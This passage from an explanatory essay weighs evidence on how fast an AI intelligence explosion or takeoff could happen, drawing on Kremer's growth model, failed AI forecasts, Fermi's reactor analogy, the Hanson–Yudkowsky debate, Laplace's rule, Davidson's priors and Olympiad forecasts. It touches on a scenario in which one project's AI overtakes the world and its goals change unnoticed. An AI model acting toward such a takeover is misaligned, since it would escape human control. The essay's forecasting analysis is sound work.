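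Growth since the 1960s is a more serious objection, because recent data are reliable. The population took about 123 years to double from one billion to two, and 47 years to double again to four. Kremer's rule implies that the next doubling should have taken less than 25 years, but it took 48. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen below 1%, whereas Kremer's rule implies about 4% for today's population. World output has also grown more slowly than it did in the 1960s. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when it was actually about 8.3 billion.

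Kremer's own model includes a reason for the slowdown. When people become rich enough, they have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces more inventors. AI could restore this feedback loop, because a company with more income can buy more chips and run more AI researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. So slow growth since the 1960s is weak evidence against an acceleration driven by AI.

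The link would still have to be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Kremer's work is evidence that it was for long stretches of history, when there were far fewer people and far less knowledge than today. His work gives little guidance on takeoff speed, because a human generation lasts about 25 years, while an AI company can put a new model to work the day it finishes training.

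## Does the lack of a takeoff so far make one less likely, or slower?

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machines would be able to do everything people can, and every predicted date that has passed so far was wrong. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions about when it will happen, but they are much weaker evidence that a takeoff will never happen, and almost no evidence about how fast one would be.

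### The record of failed forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made some of the best-known early forecasts. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) opens with a later forecast by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1968 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
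| Simon, 1965: within twenty years, machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 | Not yet |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the twentieth century | 2000 | Not yet |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years | 2023 | Not by then |

A sceptic can cite both these forecasts and the record of self-improving programs as evidence against a takeoff. The forecasters were experts, and they all erred in the same direction. From EURISKO onwards, programs that rewrote parts of themselves made quick gains and then stalled. Each time, people could name a missing ingredient, such as faster computers or more knowledge. Later researchers supplied many of those ingredients, but no intelligence explosion followed. If believers can always name another missing ingredient, they will never have to treat a failure as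 evidence against their view.

That last demand, for forecasts that could be proved wrong, is fair. But recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, when AI sped up research more than the group had expected.

A wrong date also doesn't refute a claim about speed. Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end "shortly after". The thirty years ran out in 2023, but nobody had built the machine, so the second claim is untested. Good's forecast failed at the same step, so it doesn't show what would happen after someone built the machine either.

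### Fermi's reactor

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin only when AI passes a threshold. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, suggested that the self-improvement loop might start once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who built it. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected the main acceleration to come once an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. On either view, we should expect decades of uneventful progress before a takeoff.

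Yudkowsky's illustration, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, every chain dies out, after an average of 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) splits:

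| k | Average number of splits in a chain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,700 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team pulled out the last control rod in steps, and after each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. The radiation would have levelled off again if k had been 0.9994, but k was 1.0006, so it doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

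The example supports the claim that a small change can matter a great deal, but it also shows that a threshold can be detected in advance. The chains get longer as k approaches 1, and someone with the right instruments can measure this. AI research has a rough equivalent of k. If AI caused all of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, the 0.67% calculated earlier corresponds to a k of about 0.67. A forecaster learns more from tracking k than from observing each year that no explosion has occurred.

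Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. At a k of 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each round took about a tenth of a second on average. If each round of AI improvement took six months, the pace of progress would take almost 600 years to double at the same k. A takeoff within a year or two would need a k well above 1, much shorter rounds, or both.

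Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. A pile of uranium repeats the same reaction, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice, so it has to keep finding new ones. One commenter made the more damaging objection that Fermi had a precise physical model whose predictions he could test, while Yudkowsky had not produced one for AI. The story therefore shows that a threshold is possible, but it doesn't show that AI has one.

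### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky wrote both posts during a long online debate with Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for extremely rapid self-improvement. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention helps people make the next.

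Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it is strong enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's research group. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the group could demonstrate the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

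Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. A small group that improves itself in private lacks most of those small insights.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could improve the mind doing the improving, not just its tools. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that this loop should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. Commenters replied that a growth rate can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. They also said people would do much of the work for years, so the early pace would depend on how fast people work. AI research in 2026 looks more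 like what the commenters described. AI has been speeding it up for months, the speedup has neither petered out nor exploded, and people are still doing part of the work.

In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that AI was about ten major insights away from matching the human brain. Hanson compared a mind to a city. He said a new city in the desert with a better street plan wouldn't empty New York, because a city's value comes mostly from the huge number of people there and the things they do. He expected that machines would somehow have to inherit what people already know.

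Language models got much of their ability from human writing, as Hanson's view suggests, and several large companies built them rather than one small team. Yudkowsky's view has some support too. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like to see more examples of single innovations that made a big difference. The transformer is a good candidate, since it accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

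Hanson's argument is strongest against the scenario in which one project suddenly overtakes the world. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the probability of such a scenario at much less than 1%. It would require a sudden, broadly useful advance that one project kept secret for a long time, and he considered each of those features rare. He also thought the owners would probably notice if their AI's goals changed.

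The argument is much weaker against a general acceleration of AI research. A company with a million AI researchers wouldn't need one brilliant idea, because it could produce thousands of small ones every day. Hanson himself writes in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* that innovation as a whole is smooth but that changes in how people innovate seem to be "very lumpy". Handing research over to AI would be such a change, so his view allows for this kind of acceleration.

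### How much should the absence count?

If an explosion is impossible until AI does nearly all AI research, believers and sceptics would both expect none so far, because AI hasn't reached that level. The lack of one is then not evidence for either side (the likelihood ratio is 1).

This reply is legitimate only if its supporters name the threshold in advance. Someone who expected an explosion from the first program that could rewrite its own rules, and later from the first that could write good code, has been wrong twice and should be less confident about the next threshold. If AI takes over nearly all AI research and progress does not accelerate, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

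A forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold for an explosion is should treat each year without one as some evidence against it. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that an explosion is possible, and think that if it is, it is equally likely to start at any of 20 successive doublings of capability. If 12 doublings pass without an explosion, the probability that one is possible falls to 29%, because the chance of 12 doublings without one was 40% (8/20) if an explosion was possible and 100% if it wasn't. But the chance that one starts at the next doubling rises from 2.5% to 3.6%, because the 29% is spread over only eight remaining doublings.

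| Doublings without an explosion | Chance that one is still to come | Chance that it starts at the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 41% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 29% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 17% | 4.2% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Searching a desk with 20 drawers for a letter that may not be there works the same way. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but more likely that it is in the next drawer. So sceptics can be right that an explosion has become less likely, and worriers can also be right that the immediate danger has grown.

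These numbers depend on the assumed range of possible doublings. With 40 possible doublings instead of 20, twelve failures cut the overall chance only to 41%. The chance of an explosion in the next year also depends on how fast capability doubles. With 20 possible doublings, it is 3.6% if capability doubles once a year and about 11% if it doubles three times.

### Laplace's rule and its problems

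Someone who can't even name a range might use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to failures, his rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. If each year since Good's paper counts as an attempt, then after 60 failed years the chance of ten more is

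61/62 × 62/63 × ... × 70/71 = 61/71, or 86%

which leaves a 14% chance of success within ten years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains why Laplace's rule is a poor way to forecast AI. He was estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, not how fast a takeoff would be. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt at something a 50% chance of success. If each year counts as an attempt, someone who applied the rule when AI research began in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as an attempt would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the choice of unit is arbitrary.

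Davidson's "semi-informative priors" replace the 50% starting chance with one based on how hard the project looked at the start, judging from other ambitious technologies. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then in his main version it is 1/(N + n) after n failures. A long run of failures therefore changes the forecast greatly only if the starting chance was high. With Davidson's central choice of 300 for N, the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 50% to 1.5%.

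The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried calendar years, 1% increases in the total work ever done by AI researchers, and 1% increases in the most compute anyone had used to develop an AI system:

| What counts as an attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

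Research and compute were growing fast, so Davidson expected many more attempts by 2036 than a count of years would suggest. His central figure for compute is also higher because he gave half the weight to a version that ignores most of the early failures. That version puts a number on the threshold argument by assuming that nobody could have built AGI with less than about 10^21 operations, his estimate of what a human brain performs in two weeks. On that assumption, attempts in most of the years since 1956 could not have succeeded, so their failure isn't evidence about later attempts.

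Compute has grown faster than Davidson's more cautious projection. He imagined that the largest training run by 2036 might cost $100 million, on hardware 100 times cheaper than in 2020, which would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10^26. Measured by compute, nearly all the attempts he cautiously expected by 2036 have already happened. None has produced AGI by his definition, so counting by compute gives more failures since 2020 than counting the six calendar years, but it also means that new attempts are arriving faster.

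If AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, the early failures matter even less, because success in the first few decades was unlikely anyway. Davidson's figure for calendar years rose from 4.2% to 5.4% when two breakthroughs were required instead of one, with the chance of success in the first 100 years kept the same.

He concluded that the failure so far was "not strong evidence" for a low chance by 2036. His method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become, so it was a reasonable starting point in 2021 but is a poor guide now. It is even harder to apply to takeoff, because the choice of starting date affects the result more than the failures do. Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1.6% for the next year if we count from Good's paper, but 25% if we count only the last two years, on the grounds that AI did little AI research before then.

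### Would a later takeoff be faster or slower?

Suppose only a better algorithm is missing, and companies keep buying chips while researchers look for it. If the supply of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be almost 100 times as large after a five-year delay. The company that finds the algorithm could then start with almost 100 times as many AI researchers as it could have run five years earlier. With λ at 0.7 and enough compute for their experiments, they would make progress about 25 times as fast.

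In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it got thousands of times as much computing power, each improvement would apply to all the new hardware and help produce more improvements. The extra hardware could push this feedback loop past the threshold for runaway growth, just as extra uranium can in a nuclear chain reaction. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a similar case. A project could grow enormously just by buying hardware, and reaching human-level AI would attract the money to do it.

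AI companies may already have enough hardware for much more capable AI but lack the software. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, and in 2012 he reported hopes that a single computer would match it in 20 to 30 years. A single leading AI chip now exceeds the lower figure, and AI companies own millions of chips. If someone found software as efficient as the brain, those chips could run millions of AI researchers.

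The argument fails if automating research takes longer than expected because it needs more compute. The extra chips then aren't spare, since AI needs them just to reach the starting point. The delay would also suggest a large gap in compute between AI that does some of the research and AI that does all of it, which means a slower takeoff in Davidson's 2023 model. A delay also gives people and weaker AI systems time to use up the easier ideas.

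Repeated bottlenecks would also be evidence for a slower takeoff. Suppose five advances in a row each removed an obstacle to automating research and revealed another. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 6/7 chance that the next advance will do the same. If each obstacle takes two years to overcome, three more would add six years. But if the first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, they would add only three and a half years. The time each obstacle takes is therefore more informative than the number of obstacles.

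Since GPT-3, more capable models have generally needed more training compute. This suggests that limited hardware has delayed takeoff, and so that takeoff will be more gradual. A sudden takeoff is still possible, because the chips used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it. As Ord shows, past returns can't establish what later returns will be.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The lack of a takeoff so far is little evidence of how fast one would be. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Even this would be far faster than any growth in history, so someone who expects a slow takeoff and someone who expects a fast one could both have predicted the economy of 2026 correctly.

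Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier test of their views. In late 2021 they gave probabilities that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expects smoother progress, said less than 8%, and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. If their forecasts followed from their views on takeoff, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about takeoff should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Christiano had said in advance that such a result might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, which would also roughly double the odds.

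If no AI had reached gold, the evidence would have been far weaker, because both men expected that outcome. Christiano had put its probability at about 92% and Yudkowsky at about 84%, so the same person would have moved only from 50% to 52% in Christiano's favour.

Even the success is ambiguous evidence, because AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected but by the kind of steady progress he had described. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold the year before. None of the models solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025. The contest also tested mathematics with definite answers, not whether AI can speed up its own development.

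It would take seven independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to move someone from 10% to above 90%. Success in seven mathematics contests wouldn't be enough, because the same improvement in training could explain all seven.
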